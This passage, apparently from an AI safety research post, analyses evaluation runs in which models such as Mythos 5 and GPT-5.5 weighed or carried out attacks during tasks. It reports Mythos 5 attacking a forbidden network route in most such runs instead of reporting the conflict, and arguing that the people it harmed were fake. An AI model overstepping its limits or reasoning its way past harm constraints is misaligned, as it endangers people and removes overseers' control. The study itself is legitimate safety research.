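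A low rate of attacks is even less reassuring when a model holds back mainly because of practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's exercises, but its chain of thought shows practical obstacles as the main reason it didn't proceed. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 also mostly cited obstacles when they held back, whereas the newer Claude models cited scope or harm. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 with the same priorities might attack more often.

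### Which reading fits best

Mythos 5 became more confident that it was in a simulation as the evidence against this grew, so a reasonable mistake can't fully explain its behavior. The results fit better with a model that prioritizes completing its assigned task over staying within the task's limits. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond that task. If this reading is right, the behavior shows motivational divergence in which the rival goal, completing the task, is one half of the intended objective.

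Some evidence from AISI's test doesn't depend on whether the model believed it was in a simulation. Some instructions mistakenly prohibited using the network that the model needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. The model may have correctly guessed that the restriction was an error, but it went ahead instead of stopping or reporting the conflict.

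Biased reasoning is probably part of how the task overrides the limit on harming people, not a separate explanation. A model driven only by the task would have no need to argue that the people it was harming were fake. Those arguments, and the model's response to a plain statement that the target was real, suggest that the limit still had some influence. The bias may then lower the model's estimate of the risk until continuing seems acceptable.

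Momentum explains other results better, such as the fading effect of the reminder. It could also explain some of the bias, since a transcript full of confident statements about a simulation makes another such statement more likely. To separate momentum from the priority given to the task, researchers could give a fresh copy of the model the same evidence and the same plan, presented as another agent's proposal. If the model puts the task first, the copy should accept the plan. If the model mainly follows its own past actions, the copy should be less likely to accept it.

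A knowing-doing gap is still a plausible explanation for runs in which the model never considered harm. It is less convincing for Mythos 5's answers under questioning, because the model did consider the risk in those answers and usually found reasons to dismiss it.

The source of this bias is unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favored models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. If training had strongly rewarded the habit, the share would probably have risen. But the biased reasoning could have become more severe even as it became less frequent, and the classifier counted only cases where the model recognized a constraint and argued its way around it. Comparing the reward from these episodes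 with the reward from other attempts at the same tasks would be a more direct check.
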